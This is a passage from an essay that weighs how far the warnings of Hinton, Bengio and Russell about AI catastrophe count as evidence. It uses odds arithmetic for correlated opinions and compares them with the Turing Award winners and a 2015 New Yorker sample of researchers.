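If a warning from any one of the three doubled the odds that the danger is real, three warnings with independent errors would multiply the odds by eight. But Bengio learned from both Russell and Hinton, and Hinton and Bengio reacted to the same language models. If the three researchers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, an invented figure, the effective number of opinions would be 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5. Their warnings would then multiply the odds by 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

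People cite Hinton, Bengio and Russell precisely because they are worried, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The winners of the 2018 Turing Award are a fairer group, since the judges chose them for their work on neural networks. Two of the three, Hinton and Bengio, now warn of catastrophe, and LeCun does not. If each warning doubles the odds that the danger is real, LeCun's dissent halves them, and all three err independently, then the group's views together only double the odds. Three people are also far too few to show what eminent researchers tend to conclude, or whether those with fewer ties to effective altruism conclude something different.

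A better list would predate the events that changed people's minds. In 2015, The New Yorker quoted or described the views of about ten senior AI researchers, including Hinton and Russell. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford called it ridiculous to discuss such risks so early, and Oren Etzioni asked to see the evidence. The magazine chose the researchers for their interest in the subject, so they do not represent the whole field, but it could not have chosen them for how they would react to ChatGPT seven years later. Somebody could record what each researcher thinks now and what ties they had in 2015.
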